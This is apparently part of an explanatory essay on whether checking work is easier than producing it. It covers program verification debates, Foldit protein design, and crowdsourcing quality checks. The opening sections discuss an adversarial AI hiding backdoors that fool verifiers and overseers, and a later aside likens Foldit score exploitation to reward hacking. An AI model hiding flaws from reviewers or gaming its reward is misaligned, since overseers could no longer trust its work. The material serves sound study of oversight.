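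Another commenter suggests a strict version of this policy, which accepts only programs with no loops or recursive calls (parts that call themselves). All of these halt, so the rule has no false positives, but it does have false negatives, such as a program with a loop that counts to ten. A better rule would accept more of the programs that halt, but no rule can correctly classify every program as halting or not, because that would decide the halting problem. Websites make a similar tradeoff when they let users write in a simple formatting language instead of HTML, the full language of web pages, because it is hard to check that arbitrary HTML is harmless.

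The policy holds up when the rule for accepting work is itself sound, as the ban on loops is, but it is much weaker when the rule is "accept whatever looks clearly right to me". A reply in the thread argues that verification is hard against an adversary, who will look for cases that fool both the verifier and the person deciding which cases are borderline. An overseer who can't tell that a program is doubtful won't send it back. The first commenter concedes that somebody could write a program that seems obviously to run forever but has a subtle trick that makes it stop.

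#### Demanding a proof

Other commenters argue that the writer should hand over a proof along with the program. There is no general method for deciding whether a program computes a given function, but it is easy to check a proof that it does. For a program with a loop, the proof might identify a whole number that falls with every pass and can never drop below zero. The reader only has to check those two facts to know that the loop ends. If the proof is too hard to follow, the overseer can send it back too.

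In *Program Analysis is Harder than Verification*, Cousot, Giacobazzi and Ranzato make a related comparison between finding true statements about a program and checking statements that someone has supplied. They conclude that finding true statements is harder, but they also prove versions of Rice's theorem for both tasks, so even checking is not possible in every case. In its usual form, the theorem shows that no algorithm can decide, for every program, a non-trivial property of what the program computes.

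Demanding a proof is the strongest of the replies, because the system that chose the program has to provide the proof, and an adversary gains nothing from a program it can't prove correct. A commenter on *Assurance Requires Formal Proofs, Which Are Provably Impossible* accepts that some formal proofs are impossible but still expects proven-correct software to become practical. But a proof covers only the property someone wrote down. "This program does nothing its users would object to" is hard to state exactly, unlike "this program halts", and a proof assistant, which checks proofs mechanically, can't supply the missing definition.

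#### Pointing out flaws

The first commenter also argues, as Leike does, that AI systems can find flaws for overseers to confirm. The commenter looked at entries to the Underhanded C contest, where programmers hide malicious behaviour in innocent-looking code, and found that laypeople could recognise the attacks fairly quickly once somebody pointed them out.

A third participant asks how this lets an overseer conclude that the code is safe. An AI system reports a problem, the programmers fix it, and the system checks the code again. At some point it reports no problems. The overseer then has to decide whether to believe the code is safe, with no reported flaw to confirm.

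A search that finds no flaws is evidence that there are none, but how strong that evidence is depends on how often the search would find a flaw that was there. Suppose that 20 per cent of programs contain a backdoor. If the search detects 90 per cent of backdoors and raises no false alarms, a program that passes has about a 2.4 per cent chance of containing one. If an adversary who knows how the search works hides backdoors well enough to cut the detection rate to 10 per cent, that chance is about 18 per cent, barely lower than before the search. Being able to confirm flaws easily therefore helps overseers remove them, but it doesn't establish that none remain.

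#### Counterexamples that nobody notices

The commenter who favours pointing out flaws asks for an example of a vulnerability that is still really hard to confirm after someone has explained it. The respondent argues that people would mostly fail to notice such examples even if they were common, so not having seen any is very weak evidence that they are rare. The respondent also calls jury trials wildly unreliable and takes this as a sign that jurors can be unable to verify a real error in one lawyer's case even after the other lawyer points it out.

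The warning about unnoticed examples holds for flaws that no one ever finds, but it proves less about flaws that someone can explain. The first commenter replies that difficulty comes in degrees. If some flaws would take an expert more than a lifetime to confirm, others should take an hour, ten hours or a hundred hours, and researchers can look for those. They can also settle disputes about software by experiment. If nobody can follow Alice's argument that a system is vulnerable, she can show that she is right by attacking the system. The contest entries are still weak evidence, because they are small programs written by people, and an AI system might hide a flaw across a large code base. The jury example is even weaker because, as another commenter points out, jurors may misunderstand or ignore the criteria they are meant to apply, so unreliable verdicts don't show that jurors fail to follow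 a correct argument.

The two sides also disagree about how much a verifier has to catch. One argues that reviewing a paper is easier than writing it only because reviewers may miss things, and that almost nobody would feel competent to review if missing an error carried a death sentence. The other replies that nobody would then feel competent to write papers either, and that delegating work to AI requires only a "meaningful probability" of catching a serious problem. That standard is reasonable for something like expense fraud, where the loss is limited and one discovery can end the scheme, but not when a single undetected attempt does permanent damage. A verifier with an independent 90 per cent chance of catching each attempt has about a 65 per cent chance of missing at least one of ten attempts.

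## What did the protein-folding game Foldit show?

Foldit is an online game in which players fold a model of a protein on screen while a program scores its shape. Most players know little biochemistry and could not judge a protein structure unaided, so they rely on the score. The game is a good test of how far a quick check can guide a difficult search, because researchers later compared many of the results with laboratory measurements. Those measurements provided a reliable standard of the kind that conference reviewers lack, and they revealed serious errors in the program's scoring.

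### Why a shape is hard to find but quick to score

A protein is a chain of amino acids, small molecules that come in 20 standard kinds. The chain folds into a particular shape, and the protein's function depends on that shape. Biologists can easily work out the order of the amino acids from DNA, but finding the shape is much harder. Its details are about a thousand times too small for a light microscope. X-ray crystallography usually gives the sharpest picture, but it requires a crystal of the protein, and many proteins never form one.

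A natural protein tends to settle into the shape with the lowest energy, meaning the most favourable balance of attractions and repulsions among its atoms. There are far too many possible shapes to calculate the energy of each and choose the lowest. A chain with only 100 joints, each with three positions, would have about 5 × 10^47 shapes, and Cooper, Khatib and colleagues (2010) put the number of independent ways a small protein can move at around 1,000 in *Predicting protein structures with a multiplayer online game*. The energy also changes abruptly from one shape to the next. A nearly correct shape can have a very high energy because two atoms overlap, so a search that keeps only improvements soon gets stuck.

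Foldit can score a shape in a fraction of a second. It uses the energy function of Rosetta, a protein-modelling program. The function adds up estimates of how closely the atoms pack and how their electric charges interact, among other things. Koepnick (2019) explains in the doctoral thesis *Protein design by citizen scientists* that exact quantum-mechanical calculations are impractical for molecules this large, so researchers fit the estimates to observations of real molecules. For example, some angles in the backbone, the protein's main chain, are rare in known proteins, so the function gives them a high energy. Foldit reverses the sign, so a lower energy earns a higher score, and updates the model 30 times a second as the player drags the protein.

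The textbook *Bit by Bit*, in its section *Foldit*, cites the game as a problem whose solutions are easier to check than to generate. This is true if checking means calculating the energy of a given shape. But the score doesn't show whether any other shape has lower energy, or whether Rosetta's estimates are right. *The challenge of designing scientific discovery games* (Cooper, Treuille and colleagues, 2010) explains that the designers made the game a competition between players because nobody knows the best possible score in advance.

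### Ten blind puzzles

The idea for Foldit came from volunteers who let Rosetta run on their idle home computers. A screensaver showed them the protein folding, and some asked to take part themselves. The game opened to the public in May 2008, and more than 57,000 people played it in the first two years. Players can pull on the protein directly, hold parts of it together with virtual rubber bands, or start automatic routines that make small improvements.

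Cooper, Khatib and colleagues tested the players on ten proteins whose structures were not yet public. For each protein, they took the players' best-scoring model and the best-scoring model from an automated Rosetta search with the same starting point. When the experimental structures came out, they compared both models with them. The figures below are root-mean-square distances (a kind of average) between matching atoms in the model and the experimental structure, in ångströms (Å). One ångström is a tenth of a nanometre, and a perfect match would score zero.

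| Result | Players' distance v. Rosetta's, in Å |
|---|---|
| Players ahead on five | 1.4 v. 4.5; 1.8 v. 3.7; 3.5 v. 4.3; 4.5 v. 5.2; 5.7 v. 6.6 |
| About level on three | 3.3 v. 3.5; 3.5 v. 3.3; 2.6 v. 2.3 |
| Rosetta ahead on two | 6.9 v. 5.8; 10.6 v. 5.7 |

Cooper, Khatib and colleagues describe Rosetta's models for the last two proteins as still basically incorrect. By that standard, one of the players' five wins, at 5.7 Å, is not much of a success either. The players' clearest wins are the first two in the table. Players were best at correcting a partly right model and often struggled when they started from a straight chain.

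In the puzzle where players reached 1.4 Å, the starting model was 4.3 Å from the real structure because two neighbouring strands were in each other's places. To swap them, a player had to unravel much of the protein, which made the score worse before it got better. The top player did this within about two hours, and 8 per cent of players succeeded. The automated search found some partly swapped shapes but discarded them because their energies were high. Its best-scoring model was 4.5 Å from the real structure, slightly further than the starting model.

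The players and the program used the same energy function, so the players won by searching better. They would accept a bad score for a while because they could see where a change might lead. The score was also slightly inaccurate, since a player's model 1.1 Å from the real structure scored worse than another player's model 1.4 Å from it.

Experts had already had to adjust the score before this test. In 2008 the Foldit team was preparing for CASP, an international contest in structure prediction, and tried the game on proteins from the previous contest, whose structures were already known. Cooper, Treuille and colleagues report that players often ended up with models further from the true structure than the ones they had started with. The team then added penalties based on the known structures of related proteins, which ruled out some implausible shapes. Players could then improve on their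 starting models.

### A virus protein that had resisted other methods

The game's best-known success involved a protein from the Mason-Pfizer monkey virus, which causes an AIDS-like disease in monkeys. The protein is a protease, an enzyme that cuts other proteins, and several AIDS drugs work by blocking the similar protease in HIV. Gilski, Kazmierczyk and colleagues had good crystals of the protein but could not work out its structure from the X-ray measurements (*High-resolution structure of a retroviral protease folded as a monomer*, 2011). Their method requires a rough starting model of the protein. They tried the known structures of related proteases and a model of the same protein from a different kind of experiment, nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR), but none worked.

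Foldit players started from the NMR model and made over a million new ones. ChemistryViews reports that they had an accurate model within ten days. According to Koepnick, crystallographers had been unable to solve the structure for more than a decade. The related proteases matched the core of the protein about as well as the players' model did, but were much further off in the "flap", a loop that folds over the active site. The players' model had the flap in roughly the right position, and this was enough for the researchers to solve the structure.

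The X-ray data were a much stronger check than the game's score. Gilski and colleagues set aside 5 per cent of the measurements and adjusted their structure to fit the rest. The final mismatch was about 17 per cent on the measurements they had used and 21 per cent on those they had set aside. If the structure had fitted only because of the adjusting, it should have done much worse on the second group. The players' score therefore only had to lead someone close enough to the true structure for researchers to refine and check it using the X-ray data.

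Experimental data can also help during the search. *Building de novo cryo-electron microscopy structures collaboratively with citizen scientists* (2019) describes a protein that players first tried to solve starting only from computer-generated models. They could not get close to its true shape, but they reached it in a second puzzle that included a map of the protein's density from an electron microscope.

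### Designs that scored well but would not fold

After finding the shapes of existing proteins, players tried to design new proteins. In *De novo protein design by citizen scientists*, Koepnick, Flatten and colleagues (2019) gave them a straight chain of 60 to 100 amino acids and seven days to choose a shape and a sequence that would fold into it.

A protein design is harder to check than a prediction. Researchers can usually assume that a natural protein folds into one definite shape, which they then try to find, but an invented chain may have no such shape. It will fold as intended only if its energy is lower in the intended shape than in every other shape it could take. Nobody can check all the others, and Foldit's score covered only the intended one.

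The first top-scoring designs were mostly long helices (stretches of chain coiled like springs) made entirely of amino acids that mix well with water. Most proteins have a core of water-avoiding amino acids, which helps hold the protein together because these amino acids tend to stay out of the water. A long helix has no core, but it scored better than a compact protein because a compact protein has to bend and twist to form a core. The team did not make these designs in the laboratory. Earlier experiments had shown that similar chains coil into helices, but they can't fold into a single stable structure without contacts between distant parts of the chain.

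The team added three rules to the game, each aimed at a flaw in the top-scoring designs:

- At least 30 per cent or so of the amino acids had to be buried in a core. The team first tried to measure exactly how much of the protein's surface touched water, but this was too slow for a game, so the rule counts neighbouring amino acids instead.
- Players could no longer use the two smallest amino acids, alanine and glycine, in helices or in sheets (strands lying side by side). Once a core was compulsory, players had filled it with these because they let the backbone pack tightly, which scored well. But such a core is loose enough to slide between several arrangements.
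- Large amino acids that made too few contacts with the rest of the protein now cost points. Their size had been earning them a good score even when they were badly packed or stuck out into the water.

The ban on alanine and glycine would rule out many natural proteins, which often have alanine in their helices. Koepnick accepted these false negatives partly because the rule was quick to apply. A crude rule like this one, or like the ban on loops in computer programs, can be useful if it leaves good candidates that the solver can find.

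With the rules in place, players produced compact designs, and the team chose 12 to test in the laboratory. Each test took far longer than calculating a score. The researchers ordered a synthetic gene for the design, put it into bacteria, grew the bacteria, and purified the protein. They then checked whether the protein stayed dissolved as single molecules instead of clumping, and whether it contained roughly the expected amount of helix and sheet. Six of the 12 designs passed.

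### Strained backbones

All 12 designs were bundles of three or four helices. Players had found that sheets scored worse, and competitive players had stopped trying them. To get more variety, the team limited helices to half of each protein. Players then produced many designs that mixed helices and sheets, and to the eye these looked just like experts' designs.

Before testing a design in the laboratory, the team used Rosetta to predict its structure from the amino-acid sequence alone. They rejected the design if the prediction never came near the intended shape, or if it found another shape with a similar or lower energy. This was a partial search for the competing shapes that the game's score did not account for. Of 1,141 mixed designs, 37 passed, but only 4 of those folded as intended in the laboratory. The other 33 were false positives that had passed both the game's score and the slower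 computer check.

It took a long time to find out why. Koepnick and Haydon (2019), in a blog post also called *Protein design by citizen scientists*, recall that the team announced the first mixed designs for testing in February 2015 and then had nothing to report for two years. During that time, the team built a tool to compare each player's model with a large database of proteins, but eventually dropped it because it made the game extremely slow. Players found the clue when they noticed a discrepancy in some of the design tools.

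The cause was strain in the backbone. Many of the designs bent it at angles that are unfavourable in real proteins, and Rosetta underestimated how much this would raise the protein's energy. Experts had not discovered the error because they usually built their models from fragments of natural proteins, which rarely contain such angles.

The team made the penalty for strained angles steeper, limited players to 19 kinds of turn that are common in nature, and added tools that made it easier to build a relaxed backbone. In the next round, 46 of 97 designs folded as intended. The thesis shows how the rounds compare, along with an earlier set of designs by experts:

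| Designs | Average energy of top designs, per amino acid (lower scores better) | Tested in the laboratory | Folded as intended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Players, before any added rules | −2.6 | 0 | – |
| Players, after the three rules | −2.2 | 12 | 6 (50%) |
| Players, mixed structures, before the backbone fixes | −2.1 | 37 | 4 (11%) |
| Players, after the backbone fixes | −2.2 | 97 | 46 (47%) |
| Experts, earlier study | −1.9 | 72 | 29 (40%) |

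The score was a poor guide to success across these groups. The stretched-out helices had the lowest energies, and so the best scores, but no prospect of folding. The experts' designs had the worst scores but folded almost four times as often as the players' first mixed designs. The comparison is rough, because the groups contain different kinds of protein and the players' averages include designs that never went to the laboratory.

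The rise from 11 to 47 per cent probably overstates the effect of the backbone fixes on mixed designs, because the later round included some all-helix designs, which are easier to get right. The team also introduced several changes close together, so the figures don't show how much each contributed. But the improvement is large, and a separate measurement showed far fewer unfavourable angles in the later designs.

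The review *Recent advances in de novo protein design* reports that players made more than ten million models, and that 56 of the 146 designs taken from these folded as intended. The 56 successful designs came from 36 players and covered 20 different folds, or overall arrangements of the chain, including one never seen in nature. The design with the new fold was not a top scorer, but a player had flagged it as a favourite. Players had also flagged four of the other successful designs as favourites.

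For most of the 56, "folded as intended" means only that the protein passed the tests for clumping and for the amount of helix and sheet. Determining a detailed structure is the most reliable check, but even in this field it often can't be done. The researchers determined structures for only four designs, all of which matched the players' models to within 0.9 to 1.7 Å. They had tried to crystallise 27 of the successful designs, but only seven gave usable crystals and only three of those led to a finished structure. The fourth structure came from NMR.

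### Why the score had seemed reliable

Koepnick and colleagues conclude that a scientific model which works on the cases scientists normally consider may fail on others. Any verifier may fail in the same way, because its error rate depends on the candidates it checks. Suppose that researchers test a score on 1,000 designs built from natural fragments and find that it accepts 5 per cent of the bad ones. If none of the 1,000 has a strained backbone, the test doesn't measure how the score handles strain, and the score might accept every strained design.

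Before Foldit, experts had been doing part of the checking without realising it. No trained protein designer would propose a protein without a core, so nobody knew whether Rosetta's energy function would reject one. Players didn't share the experts' habits, and their designs showed how much the function's success had depended on those habits.

Competition made the problem worse. Players weren't picking unusual designs at random but looking for whatever scored highest, which led them towards the places where the score was too generous. They did this without any intention to deceive, and often without knowing that anything was wrong. (When an AI system does well on its reward in this way without doing what people wanted, researchers call it reward hacking.)

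People inspecting the designs caught only one of the two main failures. Any structural biologist could see that a stretched-out helix was not a proper protein, but the strained designs looked right even to experts. This matters for plans that rely on people to judge an AI system's work, because reviewers are likely to catch the kinds of mistakes they already know about but may miss kinds they have never seen.

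The case also gives some grounds for optimism. Koepnick and colleagues consider the chance to improve a scientific model the project's most important benefit, and Rosetta's standard energy function now includes the stronger strain penalty. But the repair depended on laboratory results. Without them, the team could not have known that 33 of the 37 designs that passed every quick check were failures. Even with those results, cooperative players, and a good understanding of the physics, the team needed about two years to find the cause.

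### What AI has changed

AI systems now do much of what Foldit players did in 2010. AlphaFold, from Google DeepMind, predicts a protein's shape from its amino-acid sequence, and researchers can look up its predictions in a public database. In *Structural insights into proprotein convertase activation facilitate the engineering of highly specific furin inhibitors* (2025), researchers used one of these predictions to solve a crystal structure after an NMR model had failed. Gilski and colleagues had used the Foldit players' model in a similar way in 2011.

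Protein designers also use AI to generate new shapes and choose amino acids for them. They can then give the sequence to a prediction system such as AlphaFold and see whether it predicts the intended shape, a quick check that differs in kind from Rosetta's energy score. But AlphaFold learned from known proteins, so its accuracy on those is weaker evidence that it will be accurate on designs unlike anything in nature. Researchers still have to make a new protein in the laboratory to find out whether it folds.

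## How is crowd work checked when nobody holds the answers?

Crowdsourcing means giving a job to a large group of people, often strangers, through an open invitation. The organiser rarely knows who is competent or careful, so it is very important to check the work they send in. Some projects have an easy check that doesn't depend on the crowd, but in many others the organisers have to judge answers mostly by comparing them with one another.

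### Open calls

In the textbook *Bit by Bit*, the sociologist Matthew Salganik uses the term "open call" for a project that asks the public for solutions that are easier to check than to create. Foldit and the Netflix Prize were both open calls. In 2006 Netflix released about 100 million of its customers' film ratings and withheld another 3 million. It offered a million dollars for the first program to predict the withheld ratings 10 per cent better than its own system. More than 5,000 teams sent in over 40,000 entries. *Bit by Bit* points out that Netflix could not have read and understood them all, but a computer could compare each set of predictions with the withheld ratings.

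This meant Netflix could take entries from anyone. A software developer who called himself Simon Funk reached fourth place while backpacking around New Zealand, with a method no other entrant had used. Nearly all the serious competitors later adopted parts of it. Salganik thinks that if Funk had emailed the idea to a Netflix engineer, almost certainly nobody would have read it.

Crowd work can be checked without producing a number, as Peer-to-Patent shows. A US patent examiner has about 20 hours to decide whether an invention is new. From 2007, volunteers helped by looking for prior art, meaning earlier descriptions of the same invention, and voting on which ten items to send to the examiner. For one Hewlett-Packard application, an IBM engineer found an Intel manual from two years earlier. Finding the manual was hard, but the examiner only had to read it and compare it with the application.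 The patent office then rejected the application, partly because of the manual. Of the 66 applications that had completed the process, examiners rejected nearly 30 per cent mainly because of prior art that volunteers had found (*Bit by Bit*). But as with flaws in computer code, failing to find prior art doesn't prove that none exists.

In the game Eterna, players design molecules of RNA, a chemical relative of DNA, that should fold into a given shape. *Crowdsourcing for Bioinformatics* (Good and Su, 2013) groups it with Foldit as a game that relies on an automatic score and on review by other players. Eterna's researchers also made some of the designs in the laboratory and measured how they folded, so players could see where the score was wrong.

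Hidden ratings, old manuals and laboratory measurements exist independently of the crowd's opinion. Someone who pays strangers to label a million photographs usually has nothing similar to check the labels against.

### Taking a majority vote

One substitute for an answer key is to ask several people the same question and accept the most common answer. Ibrahim, Traganitis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels*, note that this treats the workers as equally reliable and statistically independent. Independence here means that, given a question's true answer, one worker's mistake doesn't make another's more likely.

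Suppose five independent workers answer yes-or-no questions and each is right 70 per cent of the time. The majority is right whenever at least three of them are, which has probability

10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² + 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 + 0.7⁵ = 0.837.

Now suppose that all the workers share the same wrong belief about a fifth of the items, and are independently right 87.5 per cent of the time on the rest. The average worker is still right 70 per cent of the time (0.8 × 0.875), but extra workers help much less.

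| Number of workers | Majority right, independent errors | Majority right, shared wrong belief |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.0% | 70.0% |
| 3 | 78.4% | 76.6% |
| 5 | 83.7% | 78.7% |
| 15 | 95.0% | just under 80% |

When workers share a wrong belief, adding more of them cannot raise accuracy above 80 per cent. Unanimous answers from five independent workers are right 98.6 per cent of the time. If the five share the wrong belief, their unanimous answers are right only 67 per cent of the time, while their split votes are right 97 per cent of the time. An organiser who re-examined only the disputed items would therefore miss the unanimous answers, which are wrong more often.

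This is hard to detect from the votes. Any two of the workers with the shared belief agree on 82.5 per cent of the items, as we would expect of independent workers who were each right about 90 per cent of the time. Keeping workers apart doesn't solve the problem, because people who have never met can share a misconception.

Workers also differ in skill, but a simple majority vote gives them all equal weight. Good and Su describe a project in which paid workers judged whether medical abstracts linked particular genes to particular mutations. The majority was right 83.8 per cent of the time, but the best worker scored 90.5 per cent on more than a thousand tasks. The researchers could identify that worker only because they had a gold standard.

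### Agreement between players

*Labeling Images with a Computer Game* (von Ahn and Dabbish, 2004) describes the ESP Game, which used agreement between players to label pictures. It showed the same picture to two strangers who could not communicate, and gave them points when they typed the same word. The picture was all they had in common, so the easiest way to match was to type something related to it, even though the game never asked them to describe it. The word they agreed on became a label for the picture. It also became a "taboo word" that later pairs could not use for that picture, which pushed them towards more specific labels.

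In four months, 13,630 people produced about 1.27 million labels. Von Ahn and Dabbish then asked 15 people who had not played the game to look at 20 pictures with six labels each. On average, they said they would use 5.1 of the six labels to describe a picture to someone who couldn't see it, and thought only 0.1 had nothing to do with the picture.

Players could break the game by agreeing in advance to type "a" every time. To prevent this, the game paired people at random and refused to pair two players with the same internet address. The designers could also look for a sudden drop in the time players took to agree, and replace live partners with recordings of earlier games. (Communication isn't always harmful. Siu, Zook and Riedl (2017), in *A Framework for Exploring and Evaluating Mechanics in Human Computation Games*, report that in another game, where players sat side by side and could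 talk, collusion was the strongest predictor of accuracy.)

The labels could also be uninformative without any cheating. A player who recognises an oak has little reason to type "oak", because a partner is more likely to type "tree" or "green". For *Rethinking the ESP Game* (2009), Robertson, Vojnovic and Weber wrote a program that guessed words using only the taboo list, not the picture. If the list contained "car" and "suv", it might guess "wheels", "vehicle" and "truck". It matched its human partner on 69 per cent of all pictures and 81 per cent of those with at least one taboo word.

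Robertson and colleagues say that many of the players' labels were so predictable that they added little, though they do not say the labels were wrong. They suggest awarding points in proportion to −log₂ *p*, where *p* is the probability that the program would have given the word. A word with a probability of one half would earn 1 point, and a word with a probability of 1 in 1,024 would earn 10. But this only rewards surprising agreement, so two players who both mistake a rare bird for the same other rare bird would also score well.

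### Hidden test questions

An organiser who knows the answers to a few questions can mix those questions in with the rest to check each worker's accuracy. Good and Su describe two games in which players looked for malaria in pictures of blood, including some for which the researchers already had the answers. The website security test reCAPTCHA similarly showed two distorted words, one known and one from a scanned text that computers had failed to read. Typing the known word correctly showed that the visitor was human, and their reading of the other helped to digitise the text.

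This method requires that workers can't tell which questions are tests, but it doesn't require them to be independent. A short test sorts people only roughly. If the pass mark is eight out of ten on yes-or-no questions, about 5 per cent of people who guess at random will pass, along with 38 per cent of those who are right 70 per cent of the time and 93 per cent of those who are right 90 per cent of the time.

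The choice of test questions can also make workers seem more accurate than they are. Organisers may prefer clear cases because they know the answers. If the tests leave out the fifth of items that everyone gets wrong, the workers in the example will score 87.5 per cent.

Test questions also give people a reason to check carefully when real errors are rare. If nobody cheats, a verifier can save effort by approving everything without looking, but if all verifiers do this, cheating becomes safe. *It Takes Two* (Zhao, Chen and Zhou, 2024) discusses this problem in blockchains, shared records that many computers maintain without a central authority. Suppose a check costs 10 cents and one submission in a thousand is bad. A verifier paid only for catching bad submissions would need $100 per catch to cover the cost. If the organiser plants errors in another 5 per cent of submissions and pays for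 catching those too, about $2 per catch is enough.

Someone still has to know where the planted errors are and judge the verifiers' reports honestly. The method also works poorly for open-ended work such as editing a paragraph, where an answer that differs from the stored one may still be good.

### A separate verification stage

For open-ended work, an organiser can ask some people to produce candidates and others to judge them. Bernstein, Little and colleagues (2015) did this in *Soylent*, a word processor that sent text to paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online market for small tasks. They found that roughly 30 per cent of the results from open-ended tasks were poor. One worker, asked to proofread a paragraph full of errors, corrected only "comradeship", probably because it was the only word the web browser had underlined. Another, asked to reword a phrase, replaced one adjective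 with ten.

Their method, Find-Fix-Verify, has three stages:

1. **Find.** About ten workers mark places that need attention, and the program keeps those that at least 20 per cent of them marked.
2. **Fix.** Three to five workers each rewrite a marked place. They can't choose an easier one.
3. **Verify.** Three to five new workers vote on the rewrites. Nobody who wrote one for that paragraph can vote.

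Bernstein and colleagues tested the proofreading version on five texts containing 49 errors they had already marked. The Find workers caught 33. The Fix workers made 62 different suggestions, of which 28 were ungrammatical, but the versions that the Verify workers chose corrected 29 of the 33 errors. Choosing at random, the Verify workers might have picked a grammatical version about 55 per cent of the time, so their 88 per cent success rate is good evidence that they could recognise better writing than the Fix workers reliably produced.

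But the process as a whole corrected only 29 of 49 errors, or 59 per cent. Most of the failures came from the Find stage, because workers could not vote on corrections to errors that too few of them had noticed. The four errors that workers found but did not fix were each next to a more obvious error, which workers corrected instead.

Separate stages prevent people from approving their own work, but workers in different stages can still lack the same knowledge. One text contained "GUI" (graphical user interface) where it should have had "GUIs". The workers didn't know what a GUI was, so they couldn't tell that the word should be plural. Adding more voters who didn't know the term would not have helped.

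### Estimating each worker's error rate

It is possible to estimate how reliable workers are from their disagreements alone. Suppose that A, B and C answer many yes-or-no questions independently, and that each is equally accurate whether the true answer is yes or no. If A is right with probability *a* and B with probability *b*, they agree when both are right or both are wrong, which gives

2 × (rate of agreement) − 1 = (2*a* − 1)(2*b* − 1).

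If A and B agree on 74 per cent of questions, A and C on 58 per cent, and B and C on 56 per cent, the three products are 0.48, 0.16 and 0.12, so (2*a* − 1)² = 0.48 × 0.16 / 0.12 = 0.64. A is then right 90 per cent of the time, B 80 per cent and C 60 per cent, and we can work this out without anyone looking up an answer. But the rates of agreement would be the same if A, B and C were right only 10, 20 and 40 per cent of the time, so we have to assume that the workers are mostly better than chance.

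Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, developed a more general method for patient records, where nobody knew the patients' true responses. It allows any number of possible answers and gives each worker a full table of error rates. Let *A*ₘ(*j*, *k*) be the probability that worker *m* answers *j* when the truth is *k*, let *d*(*k*) be the share of items whose true answer is *k*, and let *y*ₘ be worker *m*'s answer to a particular item. Then

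P(truth is *k*, given all the answers) ∝ *d*(*k*) × ∏ₘ *A*ₘ(*y*ₘ, *k*).

The symbol ∏ means we multiply the terms for all the workers, and ∝ means we then scale the results so that the probabilities of all possible answers add up to 1.

At first, nobody knows the correct answers or the workers' error rates. The computer can start by treating the majority answers as provisionally correct and using them to estimate each worker's table. It then applies the formula to get new probabilities for every item, uses those to update the tables, and repeats both steps until the numbers barely change. The result may not be the best solution, so the starting point matters.

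The tables let the model treat the same split differently depending on who voted for which answer. *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* (2025) gives error rates for 18 people who judged whether chemical compounds were suitable to make. About 61 per cent of the compounds belonged to one class. People recognised 90.5 per cent of the compounds in that class, but only 71.7 per cent in the other. If three such people split two to one, the formula gives the majority a 68 per cent chance of being right when it favours the more common class, and a 92 per cent chance when it favours the rarer one. The second figure is higher because people seldom mistake a compound in the more common class for one in the rarer class.

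In a simulation in *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026), the Dawid–Skene method was six to seven percentage points more accurate than majority voting. But the simulated workers made independent errors, as the method assumes. Real workers often find the same items difficult, and if two people make the same mistake for the same reason, the method counts it as two separate pieces of evidence. For the five workers with a shared wrong belief, it would estimate that each was right about 90 per cent of the time and the majority about 99 per cent, when the true figures are 70 and 79 per cent.

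Overconfidence of this kind is common in practice. *On the Calibration of Crowdsourcing Aggregators* (Singer, Arab and colleagues, 2026) compared methods on 39 sets of human answers. The probabilities from Dawid–Skene tended to be too high. Those from majority voting tended to be too low, when the share of votes for an answer is treated as the probability that it is right.

### Paying for informative reports

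The methods so far are ways to infer the correct answers from whatever workers report. Economists have also looked for payments that make honest reporting worthwhile when nobody can check the reports. Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser proposed one such scheme, peer prediction, in 2005. The organiser uses one worker's report to predict another's, and pays the first worker according to how accurate the prediction was.

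Suppose again that workers are independently right 70 per cent of the time, and that "yes" and "no" are equally common. A worker who thinks the answer is "yes" should expect a colleague to agree 58 per cent of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). The organiser therefore treats a report of "yes" as a prediction that the colleague will say "yes" with probability 0.58. One suitable payment, in dollars, is 1 − (1 − *q*)², where *q* is the predicted probability of the colleague's actual answer.

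| What the worker does | What the colleague does | Worker's average payment |
|---|---|---|
| Reports honestly | Reports honestly | 75.6 cents |
| Reports the opposite | Reports honestly | 73.1 cents |
| Says "yes" without looking | Reports honestly | 74.4 cents |
| Says "yes" without looking | Says "yes" without looking | 82.4 cents |

If the colleague is honest, a worker earns the most by being honest too, though looking at the question earns only about a cent more than not looking. But both workers earn more if neither looks and both always say "yes". *Equilibrium Selection in Information Elicitation without Verification via Information Monotonicity* (2016) names this as one of the two main obstacles to using peer prediction. The other is that the organiser must know probabilities like the 58 per cent in advance.

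*Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) describes a 2014 experiment in which Gao and colleagues had Mechanical Turk workers play a simple peer-prediction game and showed them what they could earn. The workers soon coordinated on untruthful reports that paid more, while people with no financial reason to be honest were more truthful. However, honesty took no effort in that game, and in real labelling work a flat payment gives people little reason to look carefully.

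Later versions compare answers across several questions. *Securely Trading Unverifiable Information without Trust* (2019) uses the example of hospitals that label medical images when nobody knows the true diagnosis. The scheme pays each hospital for the mutual information between its labels and another hospital's, meaning how much one set of labels helps to predict the other. If both hospitals always write "healthy", they earn nothing, because the labels don't vary with the images. But two hospitals that swapped "healthy" and "diseased" throughout would earn the full amount, and two that labelled images by brightness might too, because their labels would still predict each other.

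Bayesian truth serum, which Dražen Prelec proposed in 2004, doesn't require the organiser to know the probabilities in advance. Kittur (2015), in a commentary published with the Soylent paper, mentions it as one of the techniques that have improved crowd work. Each person answers a question and also predicts how others will answer. An answer then scores

log(share of people who gave it / average predicted share),

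where the average is a geometric mean, and people earn a further reward for accurate predictions. Suppose 60 people out of 100 say that Sydney is the capital of Australia and 40 correctly say Canberra. The Sydney group expects only 10 per cent to say Canberra. The Canberra group knows that the mistake is common and expects 30 per cent. The average prediction for Canberra is about 16 per cent, far below the actual 40, so "Canberra" scores +0.95 (using natural logarithms) and "Sydney" −0.30.

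Here the scoring favours a correct minority over a mistaken majority, which majority voting cannot do. It works because some people know the answer and expect others to get it wrong. If all 100 people believed that Sydney was Australia's capital, there would be no correct minority to reward.

### What a few true answers add

In the earlier example of five workers who share a wrong belief, the Dawid–Skene method would predict about one mistake in every hundred majority answers. If the organiser checks 100 randomly chosen majority answers against the true ones, about 21 will be wrong. This shows that the predicted error rate is far too low, though it doesn't identify the wrong answers outside the sample. If the 21 items have something in common, they may also show which kinds of item need an expert.

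True answers can also improve the estimates directly, because the organiser can count each worker's errors on those items. This is especially useful with only two workers, because the organiser can't work out two separate error rates from a single rate of agreement. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) had two AI models classify comments in computer code, and used 400 human labels to set the starting values for a Dawid–Skene estimate.

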